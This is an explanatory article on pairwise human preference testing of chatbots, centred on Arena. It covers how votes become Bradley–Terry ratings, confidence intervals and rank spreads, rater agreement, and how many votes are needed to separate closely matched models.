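# Human pairwise comparison as the reference test of chatbot quality: what it costs and how well it separates the best models

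## What is a pairwise human preference test, and how do votes become a ranking?

A pairwise human preference test measures chatbot quality by showing people two answers to the same request and asking which is better. The answers come from two different large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and the person judging does not know which model wrote which. One judgment carries little information, so researchers collect thousands across many pairs of models and fit a statistical model that gives each chatbot a single score. They then rank the chatbots by score.

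The method exists because much of what people ask a chatbot has no answer key. A program cannot easily mark a letter of condolence or a holiday plan the way it marks a multiple-choice exam. Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Chatbot Arena*, gave this as their reason for using human comparison when they launched the best-known test of this kind, a public voting site now called Arena. Visitors compare answers instead of grading each one separately because it is hard to hold a large crowd to one grading rubric, as Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena*. Two visitors may give the same answer different scores, but each can still say which of two answers they prefer.

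### One comparison from start to finish

On Arena, a visitor types any prompt, such as a request to explain a clause in a mortgage contract. The site sends it to two models and shows their answers side by side, labelled "Model A" and "Model B". A visitor who cannot decide may continue the conversation with both models before voting. To vote, the visitor presses one of four buttons, which stand for a win for A, a win for B, a tie, and "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) dates the "both are bad" button to 29 April 2023, a few days after the site opened. In the paper's log of 1.8 million Arena votes, that button received 19.4% of the votes in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024.

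A vote for A or for B is a decisive vote. One model's win rate against another is its share of the decisive votes between them. The preference margin, written δ, is how far that win rate is from one half. A model that wins 56% of decisive votes has a margin of 0.06.

The models' names appear right after the vote, and according to Arena's *FAQ* only votes cast before the reveal count towards the ranking. The site then draws new models for the next prompt. Some visitors try to get round the blinding by asking a model its name. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes a language-model classifier that finds these conversations so that the site can discard their votes, which make up fewer than 4% of the total. A separate filter caps votes on the most frequently repeated prompts, removing about another 10%.

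Since May 2026 Arena has also counted some votes made outside the four-button format. They come from ordinary one-model chats that the site turns into a two-model comparison partway through, and only a choice of A or B enters the ranking. These votes favoured the answer on the left, so Arena now estimates that bias and removes it when it calculates the scores.

### Who votes, and what the votes are for

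Raters, the people who judge the answers, may be volunteers or paid workers. A public site relies on volunteers who bring their own prompts, which lets it reach many people. By January 2024, Arena had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 people, in more than 100 languages. But nobody selects these voters, and Chiang and colleagues expected most of them to be hobbyists and researchers. A paid crowd panel consists of workers whom a company or research team hires, often through a marketplace such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, to judge answers according to instructions. Even a small panel can produce a lot of data. One set of human preference data from the AI company Anthropic holds about 339,000 conversations from 143 people.

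Expert panels produce even fewer votes, because their members check what they read. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, collected about 3,000 expert votes on answers to 80 fixed questions and compared them with a similar number of votes from the public site. Chiang and colleagues later gave a random sample of Arena comparisons to graduate students at the University of California, Berkeley, who fact-checked the answers with a search engine before choosing. Inter-rater agreement, the share of cases in which two raters reach the same verdict, was 73% to 83% between a student and the original visitor. Between two students, it was 79% for one pair of models and 90% for another. The researchers attributed most of the visitors' lower agreement to factual errors the visitors had overlooked.

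Some tests combine these settings. *DSArena* (2026), which applies blind voting to data-science reports, lists two other specialised sites: Copilot Arena, where programmers make comparisons inside their own coding tools, and SciArena, where researchers vote on long answers to scientific questions.

Developers also use this kind of vote to train chatbots, through reinforcement learning from human feedback. The system learns from many comparisons which sort of answer people favour, and the developer adjusts the chatbot to produce more of it. Training depends on which answer to a particular prompt was better, and both answers may come from the same model. In evaluation, which is the subject here, the answers serve only as evidence about the two models that wrote them. Arena's *How It Works* tells visitors that the company shares some of their feedback with developers to help them build better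 models, so the two uses overlap in practice.

### Arena and its choice of pairs

Arena opened on 24 April 2023 under the name Chatbot Arena. Six researchers, most of them at Berkeley, founded it within LMSYS, a research collective that also built the chatbot Vicuna. Zheng and colleagues' first ranking used 4,700 votes to compare nine openly available models, and Vicuna came first. In September 2024 the project moved to its own site, lmarena.ai (LMSYS, *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena*, 2024). In April 2025 it became a company, Arena Intelligence Inc., which traded as LMArena until it took the name Arena in January 2026. During 2026 the company reported more than 10 million monthly users and more than 82 million votes in total.

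The site has hundreds of models, so its operators need a way to choose which two a visitor sees. In the first week the founders favoured pairs they expected to be well matched, then switched to drawing pairs at random. By 2024 Chiang and colleagues had an adaptive rule that showed each pair with a probability proportional to how much one more vote on it would reduce the uncertainty about its win rate. In a simulation, the rule needed 4,400 votes to estimate the win rates between all pairs to a given precision, compared with 6,800 for random drawing. The saving was much smaller for the models' overall scores, which took 16,400 votes with the rule and 17,200 with random drawing.

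The current policy is simpler. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, publicly available models typically have equal chances of appearing, with adjustments "for leaderboard integrity and overall user experience". An April 2026 version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, gave the example of showing new and leading models more often. A model needs at least 1,000 votes to join the ranking.

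Drawing pairs of models unevenly would distort a simple count of wins, because a model that mostly met weak opponents would win more often. Arena corrects for this by weighting each comparison inversely to how often that pair is drawn. It acknowledges that this correction widens the margins of error and leaves more models tied.

### From votes to ratings

At first Arena used the Elo system from competitive chess. After every game, Elo adjusts a player's rating in proportion to the difference between the actual result and the expected one, so recent games weigh more than old ones. This suits chess players, whose strength changes, but not language models with fixed weights. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) reported that the ratings varied considerably under Elo. In December 2023 the site switched to the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 method that uses all the votes at once and ignores their order.

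Bradley–Terry gives every model a strength s and assumes that the probability of X beating Y depends only on the difference between their strengths:

P(X beats Y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(X) − s(Y))))

When the strengths are equal, the probability is one half, and it rises towards one as X's advantage grows. A computer then finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable, a procedure called maximum likelihood estimation. Adding the same amount to every strength leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between scores are meaningful.

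For publication Arena stretches these strengths onto the familiar chess scale. The notebook code that *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024) reproduces uses a scale of 400, base 10 and a starting value of 1000. If Δ is the rating gap between two models on this scale, the stronger one's expected win rate is

1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

A gap of 400 points therefore means odds of ten to one. Smaller gaps translate as follows:

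| Rating gap Δ | Expected win rate of the stronger model |
|---|---|
| 5 | 50.7% |
| 10 | 51.4% |
| 20 | 52.9% |
| 50 | 57.1% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
| 400 | 90.9% |

Near the middle of the range, seven rating points are worth about one percentage point of win rate.

The statistical model allows only wins and losses, so LMSYS counted each tie as half a win and half a loss for each chatbot. This common practice pulls the two chatbots' ratings closer together, which is reasonable if a tie means the answers were equally good, but less so if it means the rater could not tell which was better.

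Giving each model a single strength rating is also a strong assumption. Suppose people preferred X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, perhaps because each is best at a different sort of task. No three numbers could reproduce all three preferences, so the fitted ratings would be a compromise. In Arena's first data, Zheng and colleagues found that the ratings predicted the actual win rates relatively well.

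### An example with three models

Take three imaginary models, X, Y and Z, and 100 votes on each pair. For simplicity, nobody presses "both are bad".

| Pair | First model better | Second model better | Tie | Score with ties as half-wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X against Y | 52 | 40 | 8 | 56 to 44 |
| X against Z | 66 | 26 | 8 | 70 to 30 |
| Y against Z | 56 | 36 | 8 | 60 to 40 |

X has 126 points in all, Y has 104 and Z has 70. When every pair has the same number of votes, the best-fitting ratings are the ones that make each model's predicted total equal its actual total. If Z's rating is fixed at 1000, Y's is 1082 and X's is 1135.

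These ratings can be checked against the votes. The 53-point gap between X and Y predicts a score of 57.5 for X, compared with 56 in the table. Against Z, X's predicted score is 68.5, compared with 70 in the table. The two predictions should add up to the table's total of 126, and they do. The fit smooths the results a little because X's large win over Z also counts as evidence about X against Y. Using indirect evidence this way lets a ranking include models that have rarely been compared directly.

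Another 300 visitors would have voted somewhat differently and produced different ratings. A confidence interval shows how much the ratings might vary. If researchers repeated the whole collection many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value, which is the one that unlimited votes from the same population would give. The estimated gap between X and Y is 53 points, with a 95% interval from about −2 to 107. Because the interval includes zero, these votes do not settle whether people prefer X to Y. With ten times as many votes in the same proportions, the interval would shrink to between 36 and 70 points, and X would clearly rank above Y.

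In real rankings, too, some models score too closely to separate. LMArena's *Arena-Rank* lists the top ten models from votes that the company released in July 2025. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 1124 points and an interval from 1118 to 1131, which lay entirely above the other models' intervals. OpenAI's o3 came fourth with 1079, about one point above a version of GPT-4o, and both had intervals of nearly seven points either way. Arena now publishes a "rank spread" for such cases, which runs from a model's best possible rank to its worst. The best is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of its own. Arena treats two models as tied if their spreads overlap. Among those ten models, the rule places o3 anywhere from second to ninth.

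This kind of interval accounts only for random variation in who voted and what they voted on. More votes from hobbyists give a more precise estimate of what hobbyists prefer, but don't show whether accountants would agree.

### Discriminative power

Discriminative power is how reliably a test with a given number of judgments detects a real difference between two models. It depends on the size of the difference, the number of votes, and what people ask. For example, Chiang and colleagues compared a 2023 version of GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b-chat, a weaker open model, on 30 prompts from each of several topics that Arena's visitors had raised. A model judge, a language model standing in for the human rater, picked the better answers. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the comparisons on Python game programming and 53.3% on film recommendations.

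Thirty programming prompts are plenty to tell these two models apart, because a fair coin flipped 30 times would come up heads 29 or more times less than once in thirty million tries. On the film prompts, GPT-4 scored the equivalent of 16 wins out of 30. A fair coin would do at least that well 43% of the time, so the film prompts alone give no good grounds for saying which model is stronger.

The film test was still a reasonable test of film recommendations. A test is valid if its results track the quality it is meant to measure, and the two models probably did recommend films about equally well. A test can also have high discriminative power without being valid. Ranking chatbots by the average length of their answers would clearly separate most of them after a modest number of prompts, but it would show very little about which ones people find useful. Collecting more votes cannot make an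 invalid test valid, but it can restore lost discriminative power, at a rate that depends steeply on the margin.

A test can lose statistical power while remaining just as valid. For the imaginary models X and Y, 3,000 votes were enough to order them at a gap of 53 points. If an improved version of Y cut the gap to 10 points, the same number of votes would leave an uncertainty of about 17 points either way, which is too much to tell which model ranks higher, even though the visitors would be just as careful and their preferences just as real.

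## Why is human preference still the reference for chatbot quality?

Researchers accept the cost of collecting votes because cheaper measures don't reliably identify good answers to open-ended requests. The oldest of these compare a chatbot's answer with a reference answer written by a person. BLEU and ROUGE, developed for machine translation and summarisation, count the words and short phrases that the two texts share. These counts make sense if good answers resemble one another, but in conversation they often don't. *ACUTE-EVAL* (Li, Weston and Roller, 2019) gives the example of "What are you doing tonight?", which has many good answers with hardly a word in common. If the reference is "I'm staying in to watch a film", the answer "Dinner with my sister" scores zero, while "I'm staying in to watch a fire" scores nearly full marks.

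*Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2016 study in which word-counting measures correlated only very weakly with human judgement. Newer measures compare meanings instead of exact words, but they still need references that cover every acceptable kind of answer, which are hard to collect, as *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) points out. Another old measure, perplexity, is based on the probability a model assigns to the reference answer, not on what the model itself writes. A developer can therefore change how a model generates text, and greatly change what people think of it, with almost no change in its perplexity.

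Other tests ask only questions that have a correct answer. They measure real abilities, but not always ones that matter much in conversation. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had ten AI agents each turn the same base model into a chatbot, then tested the chatbots on 20 benchmarks (standard test sets) and in blind pairwise votes by people. Scores on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, had a rank correlation of only 0.10 with the ratings from people, on a scale where 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated and −1 means they are opposite.

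With ten models, chance alone could produce any correlation below about 0.65, so this does not prove that mathematical skill is irrelevant to voters. Still, the chatbot with the best AIME score, 66.7%, ranked eighth of ten with voters. It was trained to reason at great length before answering, and in 8.6% of its answers the reasoning used up the length limit, so the site had to ask it for a final answer.

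Some tests with answer keys rank models much as people do. In IFEval, a program checks whether an answer obeys instructions about its form, such as a word limit. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, found a rank correlation of 0.919 between IFEval and Arena's human ranking across 23 models. That is surprisingly high for such a narrow test, and it could only be found by comparing IFEval's scores with a human ranking.

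Human rankings are still the reference for chatbot quality because chatbots are meant to be useful to people. An explanation has largely failed if its reader finds it useless, whereas a proof can be correct even if nobody likes it. Huang and colleagues similarly argue that the final test of a model built to serve people is whether users prefer it. On this view, a vote is close to a direct measure of quality, while a word count or an exam score is at best a sign of it.

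The argument for human preference is weaker for models used for work other than chat. Lambert (2024), in *ChatBotArena*, wrote that a company needs Arena if chat is its product, but needs it much less if chat is one of many things its system does. He considered A/B testing the gold standard, in which a company gives different users different versions of its product and compares the results. But a company needs an existing product to run A/B tests and can run them only on its own models, while Arena lets outsiders compare models from competing companies.

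### How automatic tests win acceptance

If the goal is to measure human preference, an automatic test has to be checked against it. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2025), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, describe platforms such as Arena as the gold standard, despite their faults. They note that the developers of four popular automatic benchmarks, AlpacaEval, WildBench, MixEval and Arena-Hard, all supported their benchmarks by reporting high correlations with Arena.

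AlpacaEval uses a model judge to compare each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of GPT-4 Turbo. In early 2024, its known weakness was that longer answers tended to score higher. When researchers told GPT-4 Turbo to be concise, its score against its own normal answers fell from 50% to 22.9%. When they asked it for as much detail as possible, the score rose to 64.3%.

Dubois and colleagues corrected this with a regression that predicted the judge's verdict from which model wrote the answer, how its length compared with the other answer's, and how difficult the instruction was. They set the length difference to zero to estimate the verdict for answers of equal length. The correction narrowed the swing to between 41.9% and 51.6%. It also raised the rank correlation with Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, which the researchers counted as evidence that the new scores reflected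 human preferences better. The rise fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.07).

Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, built Arena-Hard from Arena's own prompts. They started with 200,000, used a language model to grade them for qualities such as specificity and complexity, and kept 500. A model judge then compared answers to these prompts, for about $20 per model tested. The best-known result, a 98.6% correlation with Arena, comes from a favourable comparison with Arena's ranking on hard English prompts, after both rankings were adjusted for length and formatting. The correlation with Arena's ordinary English ranking was 93.2% across 20 models.

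Rank correlation is also a poor measure of how well a benchmark separates models. In the same 2024 comparison, the older benchmark MT-Bench had an 89.9% correlation with Arena, not far below Arena-Hard's. But only 22.6% of model pairs had non-overlapping confidence intervals on MT-Bench, compared with 87.4% on Arena-Hard and 85.8% on Arena itself.

Researchers still validate benchmarks against human preference. In 2025 Liu and colleagues introduced AlignEval, which rests on the idea that a model that is good at judging answers is also good at writing them. Each model under test picks the better answer in 2,671 pairs, and its score depends on how often it agrees with a strong model's verdicts. The average of the AlignEval and IFEval rankings had a correlation of about 0.95 with Arena's ranking. The researchers knew that Arena was not a true gold standard, because of possible biases and an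 opaque process for collecting data, but they used it "due to the lack of better alternatives".

Liu and colleagues also rechecked the older benchmarks and found that length-controlled AlpacaEval now had a correlation of only 0.746 with Arena, and Arena-Hard 0.905. They suggested that the stronger models in their sample were harder to rank. Their published scores support this. The 23 models ranged from 10th to 119th place on Arena, and models that far apart are easy to rank. Among the ten highest alone, Arena-Hard's correlation with Arena is about 0.34. The version of AlignEval that uses verdicts from Anthropic's Claude has a correlation of about 0.47 among those ten, compared with 0.885 among all 23. Ten models allow only a rough estimate, but a benchmark's high correlation can clearly come mostly from separating strong models from weak ones.

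The practice continued in 2026. *DR-Arena* (2026), an automatic test of agents that research questions on the web, relied on a rank correlation of 0.94 with Arena's separate ranking of search systems. Arena now publishes early scores from a model that it trained on millions of human votes. It reports that these scores have a rank correlation above 0.98 with later live results, and it updates each score once enough people have voted.

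A benchmark that matches Arena's ranking doesn't show that the ranking is right, because matching it would also reproduce any mistakes. Dubois and colleagues preferred to call Arena a "silver standard". Arena is the reference partly because of its size. In 2024 it was the largest public source of human evaluations and covered the most models.

### Why raters compare answers instead of scoring them

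When a crowd of raters scores answers one at a time, it is hard to hold them all to one grading standard. Raters also tend to judge later systems against the first one they saw, and their scores drift over time. Someone who compares two answers applies the same strictness to both, so most of these differences cancel out.

The 2019 ACUTE-Eval study tested this idea on the chatbots of its day. Researchers at Facebook showed crowd workers two whole conversations side by side and asked, for example, which chatbot they would prefer for a long conversation or which sounded more human.

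The researchers first looked for the wording that produced the most agreement. About 20 workers per question compared a conversation between two people with one involving a weak, repetitive chatbot. When the researchers asked which speaker was more boring, 69.6% of workers gave the same answer. When they asked workers to suppose that one speaker was interesting and the other boring, and to say which was the interesting one, 86.7% agreed. With so few workers, the difference is only three or four people, but it suggests that some apparent disagreement about chatbots comes from people interpreting the question differently.

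The team then compared its method with existing scores from one-at-a-time ratings. In conversations about Wikipedia topics, four chatbots and a human formed ten pairings. Pairwise comparison showed a statistically significant difference in how engaging the speakers were in eight of those pairings, and the scores showed one in six. But in small talk between invented characters, comparison showed a significant difference in only three of nine pairings, and the scores showed one in five.

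Comparison did find all nine when the workers read self-chats, in which each chatbot talked to itself. Self-chats are cheaper because nobody has to hold the conversations, but their results can be misleading. One chatbot came fourth of seven when it talked with people but last in self-chat, where it quickly started producing nonsense. The test's added sensitivity therefore came partly from exposing a fault that users would rarely see.

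In 2022, Smith and colleagues ran a broader comparison of five evaluation designs on three pairs of models. Every pair included BlenderBot 3B, which the researchers expected to be the better model. They compared it with the same model without a minimum answer length of 20 tokens (words or parts of words), a version with about one-thirtieth as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and a version without the final training on dialogue. Crowd workers judged which model they preferred, which seemed more human and which was more interesting.

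The table gives BlenderBot 3B's win rate as a range across the three questions. A higher rate means the test detected the expected difference more clearly. In designs where workers saw only one model, the researchers randomly paired ratings of the two models and counted how often BlenderBot 3B's was higher.

| Design | Answer length | Model size | Dialogue training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two answers at each turn | 74–84% | 49–55% | 85–93% |
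| Choose between two whole conversations with people | 77–85% | 56–61% | 54–70% |
| Choose between two self-chats | 73–83% | 55–57% | 61–66% |
| Mark one model's answers at each turn | 52–60% | 52–59% | 60–64% |
| Score one model from 1 to 5 at the end | 58–65% | 60–66% | 70–73% |

Pairwise designs were clearly better at detecting the difference in length, probably because the difference is obvious when two answers appear side by side. This sensitivity is also a drawback, since length is a surface cue that can sway raters. For dialogue training, choosing at each turn worked best. Part of its lead comes from the researchers crediting each conversation to the model that won more turns. On the preference question, counting turns separately gives 82% instead of 93%, still ahead of the 71% from final scores. Workers who compared whole conversations did no better than those who gave single scores,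 and on two of the three questions they did much worse.

The size pair matters most for comparing today's best models because its two models behaved alike and differed only slightly in quality. On this pair, the simple final score did best. It beat comparing whole conversations by only four or five percentage points, with about 70 scores per model, so its lead may be partly luck. Final scores also varied more than the other methods when the researchers repeated the analysis on separate portions of the data. Scores depended so much on the day that the team had to rate all four models at the same time. Comparison is therefore more practical for a ranking that adds new models every week, but these experiments don't show that it is always more sensitive.

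### If raters disagree, what does a ranking mean?

Raters often disagree about which of two answers is better. In 2022, OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, reported that the workers who produced its training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and a second group agreed 77% of the time. The same year, Anthropic's paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant reported about 63% agreement between its researchers and its crowd workers, compared with the 50% expected from random choices.

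Careful evaluation does not always produce agreement among human judges. Zhao and colleagues recruited four computer science students, gave them guidelines and unlimited time, and asked them to judge answers to open questions such as how to improve the education system. The students compared four pairs of models on five qualities, including reasoning and writing style. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 100 is perfect agreement, the 20 agreement scores ranged from −12 to 27.

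A ranking can be stable even when individual raters often disagree. Suppose that on every prompt 60% of raters prefer model X's answer to model Y's. Two raters both choose X with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and both choose Y with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so they agree 52% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected if they tossed coins. But if 1,000 such raters vote independently, the chance that X fails to win a majority is less than one in a billion.

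If raters prefer one model's answer with probability ½ + δ on every prompt, two raters agree with probability ½ + 2δ². Because δ is squared, a small preference barely raises agreement above one half, but it still adds up over thousands of votes. Raters can also agree often when neither model is ahead. If 84% of raters favour the same answer on each prompt, two raters agree 73% of the time, the same rate as at OpenAI. Yet the models tie if X wrote the favoured answer to half the prompts and Y to the other half. Agreement measures how clear the individual choices are, so it doesn't show whether they favour one model overall, which is what determines a ranking.

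Zhao and colleagues also argue that if the best models answer many everyday requests about equally well, split votes are useful information about the models and belong in the ranking.

Averaging only removes errors that point in different directions, however, so it does not help when most raters overlook the same false claim.

### What preference leaves out

People can therefore prefer an answer that is wrong or does them no good. Arena's visitors missed factual errors that fact-checking students caught. The second half of the RSI Arena experiment suggests that training on such votes may make chatbots more popular without raising their benchmark scores much. Each agent received between 213 and 276 comparisons involving its own chatbot and had three more days to improve it. Eight of the ten chatbots then did better with voters against a reference model from Nvidia. Their benchmark scores barely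 moved, and changes in voter preference and benchmark scores had no clear relation (a rank correlation of −0.19).

The chatbot that gained most had lengthened its median answer from 61 tokens to 508. That may have been a real improvement, since many of its earlier answers were very short. A more worrying case is a chatbot that gained 68 rating points relative to the reference model while its score on a test of harmful compliance, which measures how much useful help a model gives with dangerous requests, rose from 2.6 to 24.5. People asking ordinary questions had little reason to notice that change.

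Developers can test accuracy and safety separately, and can ask experts to check answers before voting. This is a good reason to keep human preference as the reference for how well an answer serves the person who asked. But preference is only one part of a chatbot's quality, and the top-ranked model may be worse than its rivals in ways that voters cannot see.

A single ranking also has to combine the votes of people who want different things. If half of all raters like detailed answers and choose X 90% of the time, while the other half like brief ones and choose Y 90% of the time, the ranking shows a tie even though most raters have a clear preference. If the raters who like detail make up 60% of voters, X wins 58% of the votes and ranks first, but the ranking would serve the other 40% badly. Arena acknowledges that users value different qualities, and preferences can also vary between demographic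 groups, so the result depends on who votes. In 2024 Lambert noted that 77% of Arena's data was in English, and that people generally accepted that its users were biased against refusals.

Separate rankings are the obvious remedy, and by 2024 Arena had several, including ones for English, Chinese and coding. Lambert chose the one for English prompts that excluded very short ones. But each ranking then has fewer votes, so the rankings that best fit a particular user are also the worst at separating models of similar quality.

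## How many votes does it take to separate two models, and how easily is a close ranking upset?

The number of votes needed to separate two models depends mainly on the preference margin δ, which is how far the win rate is from 50%. A few dozen votes are enough if raters prefer one model 76% of the time, but the same test takes about 26,000 votes if they prefer it 51% of the time.

### From a margin to a number of votes

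Suppose raters cast n decisive votes between models X and Y. If people like the two equally, each vote is like a fair coin toss, and X's share of the votes will usually be near one half. The standard error, which measures how far the share typically differs from one half, is 1/(2√n). It is five percentage points with 100 votes and half a point with 10,000.

Researchers conventionally use a two-sided test at the 5% level, reporting a difference only when one model's observed share of the votes is more than 1.96 standard errors above or below one half. Two equal models would pass that limit 5% of the time.

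A test should also catch a difference that is really there. Its power is the probability that it does so for a margin of a given size, and researchers often aim for 90%. If X's true win rate is ½ + δ, the observed share falls more than 1.28 standard errors below that value 10% of the time. For 90% power, the true win rate therefore has to lie 1.96 + 1.28 standard errors from one half:

δ = (1.96 + 1.28) / (2√n)

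Solving for n gives the number of decisive votes:

n ≈ 2.63 / δ²

Separating two models takes about 730 votes if one wins 56% of the time (δ = 0.06). Halving the margin to 0.03 quadruples the number to about 2,900, because the standard error must also halve, and it shrinks only with the square root of the number of votes. The table applies the formula to a range of rating gaps.

| Rating gap | Win rate of the stronger model | Margin δ | Decisive votes |
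|---|---|---|---|
| 205 | 76.5% | 0.265 | 37 |
| 97 | 63.6% | 0.136 | 140 |
| 50 | 57.1% | 0.071 | 510 |
| 25 | 53.6% | 0.036 | 2,000 |
| 7 | 51.0% | 0.010 | 26,000 |
| 1 | 50.1% | 0.001 | 1.3 million |

For gaps below about 100 points, the answer is close to 1.27 million divided by the square of the gap.

### When a test finds no difference

A test may find no significant difference simply because it had too few votes. If the real gap is 7 points, a test with 2,000 votes detects it only about 15% of the time. With that many votes, a lead has to reach about 15 points to be significant, so any lead the test does detect will look at least twice as large as it really is.

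A researcher who wants to show that two models are about equal should report which rating gaps the votes rule out. If 2,000 votes split evenly, the 95% interval for the win rate runs from 47.8% to 52.2%, which excludes a gap of 20 rating points but not one of 7.

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, recommends starting with a pilot of 30 to 100 votes and using the formula to see whether a full test is affordable. In Lee's example, a model wins 56% of 50 votes, so a full test would take 731 votes. Lee considers 500 or fewer typical for a pair on Arena, so finding no difference there would not be evidence that the models are equal. But such a small pilot is very imprecise. Its 56% result is compatible with any true win rate from 42% to 70%, and at 70% a full test would take only 66 votes. The pilot can show that the difference is probably not huge, but not whether detecting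 it would take 500 votes or 5,000.

### What the formula takes for granted

The formula treats votes as independent, but votes from one person reflect the same tastes. Suppose each member of a paid panel judges the same two models ten times, and any two votes by the same person have a correlation of 0.1. The required number of votes is then multiplied by 1.9 (1 + 9 × 0.1). Outsiders can't make this correction for Arena, because its public data do not identify the voters and one person may have voted many times, as *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) points out. Lee looked for correlation between votes on the same prompt and found almost none. But more than 99.9% of the prompts had only one vote for a given pair, so very few could show a correlation. The check also did not address repeat voters.

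The formula also counts only decisive votes. In Lee's Arena data, the median tie rate was 11.4%, rising to 21.1% among the closest pairs, where votes are scarcest. At the higher rate, it takes about 2,500 votes to get 2,000 decisive ones. Counting ties as half-wins does not reduce the number of votes needed, because for close pairs the smaller margin cancels out the smaller random variation.

A third assumption is that the researcher decides the number of votes in advance. If someone checks after every hundred votes and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm rises above 5%. According to LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* of May 2025, the site tested a new public model until it had 3,000 votes, or fewer if its confidence interval already separated it from its neighbours in the ranking. Stopping early in this way requires stricter evidence than the usual limit of 1.96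 standard errors.

### What a leaderboard gains by pooling votes

The formula considers one pair at a time. Collecting 2,000 votes on each of the 990 pairs that 45 models form would take nearly two million votes. A Bradley–Terry ranking needs far fewer, because it also compares two models through their results against other models. If the 45 models are about equally strong and the votes are evenly spread, 88,000 votes separate any two of them as reliably as 2,000 direct votes would. Each model then takes part in about 3,900 votes, of which only about 89 are against any given opponent.

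That is roughly twice as many votes per model as a direct test needs, because both ratings are uncertain, but each vote helps to rank a model against all 44 others. By the same calculation, two models with 3,000 decisive votes each can be reliably distinguished if their ratings differ by at least 29 points.

*Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) rated 45 models using a public set of 140,000 Arena votes, with more than 2,000 votes for each model. The ratings had 95% intervals of about ±6 to ±12 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro was clearly first, but the models in second to eighth place were within 19 points of one another. OpenAI's o3 led a version of GPT-4o by 1.3 points. If that were the true gap, a direct test between the two would need about 700,000 decisive votes to detect it.

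Ranking many models also creates more chances for error. Placing one model means comparing it with 44 others, and if all were equal, tests at the 5% level would produce about two false differences. Neuhof and Benjamini therefore required stronger evidence from each comparison. Their range of possible ranks was the same as Arena's own "rank spread" for about half the models and wider for the rest. Google's Gemma 3 27B, for example, could rank anywhere from 11th to 24th, compared with 14th to 24th by Arena's method.

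Pooling works only if a single strength score describes each model well. Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons*, found many circular preferences in Arena's votes, but these made a single ranking fit the votes only slightly worse. On average across pairs, the Bradley–Terry order agreed with 62.6% of preferences. Choosing the winner of each pair separately, without requiring a consistent order, would have raised this only to 63.7%.

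### How often real comparisons are close

Lee measured the margins in older Chatbot Arena data, using the 34 pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes. Six pairs (17.6%) had margins of 0.10 or less, and Lee says such pairs require 500 votes or more to separate. That figure fits the six pairs' median margin of 0.072, which takes 506 votes by the formula, but a margin of exactly 0.10 takes only 263. Because the sample is small, the true share of pairs this close could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 34%.

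Most of the pairs were easy to separate. The median margin among all 34 was 0.321, a win rate of 82%, which 26 votes are enough to detect. Lee writes in the abstract that most comparisons have small margins, but these figures do not support that. However, Lee suggests that the sample might favour easy pairs because comparisons with a clear winner tended to attract more votes.

The same analysis also found many close comparisons in votes on images and computer code. In Pick-a-Pic, people chose between images that two models had made from the same prompt. Of 5,016 comparisons with at least ten decisive votes, 14.2% had margins of 0.10 or less. In BigCodeArena, where raters can run the programs before voting, 27 of 66 pairings (41%) were that close. The median margins among these close comparisons were 0.045 and 0.049, so by the formula, separating the two models would take about 1,300 and 1,100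 votes respectively. Lee's figures of about 1,600 and 1,364 seem to be based on 95% power instead of the stated 90%.

Both percentages are uncertain because some comparisons had as few as ten votes. A model with a true win rate of 65% has a 46% chance of winning only four to six of ten votes, which would make it look closer to its rival than it is. Each Pick-a-Pic comparison also covers a single prompt, so it is weak evidence of how close the two models are overall.

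### Whether spending votes differently helps

Lee proved that spending more votes on the kinds of prompts that best reveal a difference between two models does not help when that difference is spread thinly over many kinds. The information in a vote is roughly proportional to the square of the margin on that kind of prompt, so if the margin is the same for every kind, moving votes around changes nothing.

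The proof also applies when the evaluator does not know which kinds of prompt the models differ on. Suppose 10% of prompts are about law, but the evaluator gives them only 2% of the votes. In the worst case, the models differ only on legal prompts, and the evaluator will probably miss the difference. Giving each kind of prompt votes in proportion to how common it is avoids under-sampling any kind. Lee showed that no other allocation does better in the worst case by more than a constant factor.

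A difference concentrated in one group of prompts can take fewer votes to detect if the evaluator tests only those prompts. If X wins 70% of votes on one fifth of prompts and 50% on the rest, it wins 54% overall, a lead that takes about 1,640 votes to detect. Sixty-six votes would be enough on the fifth where X is better. But the evaluator first has to find those prompts, which also takes votes, and the result then describes only them.

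Lee tried both strategies on existing votes. On Arena, a first round of screening followed by a focus on the most promising kinds of prompts brought no average gain. On the 80 fixed questions of MT-Bench, it raised average power across 15 pairs from 6.7% to 8.1%, though most of the pairs did not benefit.

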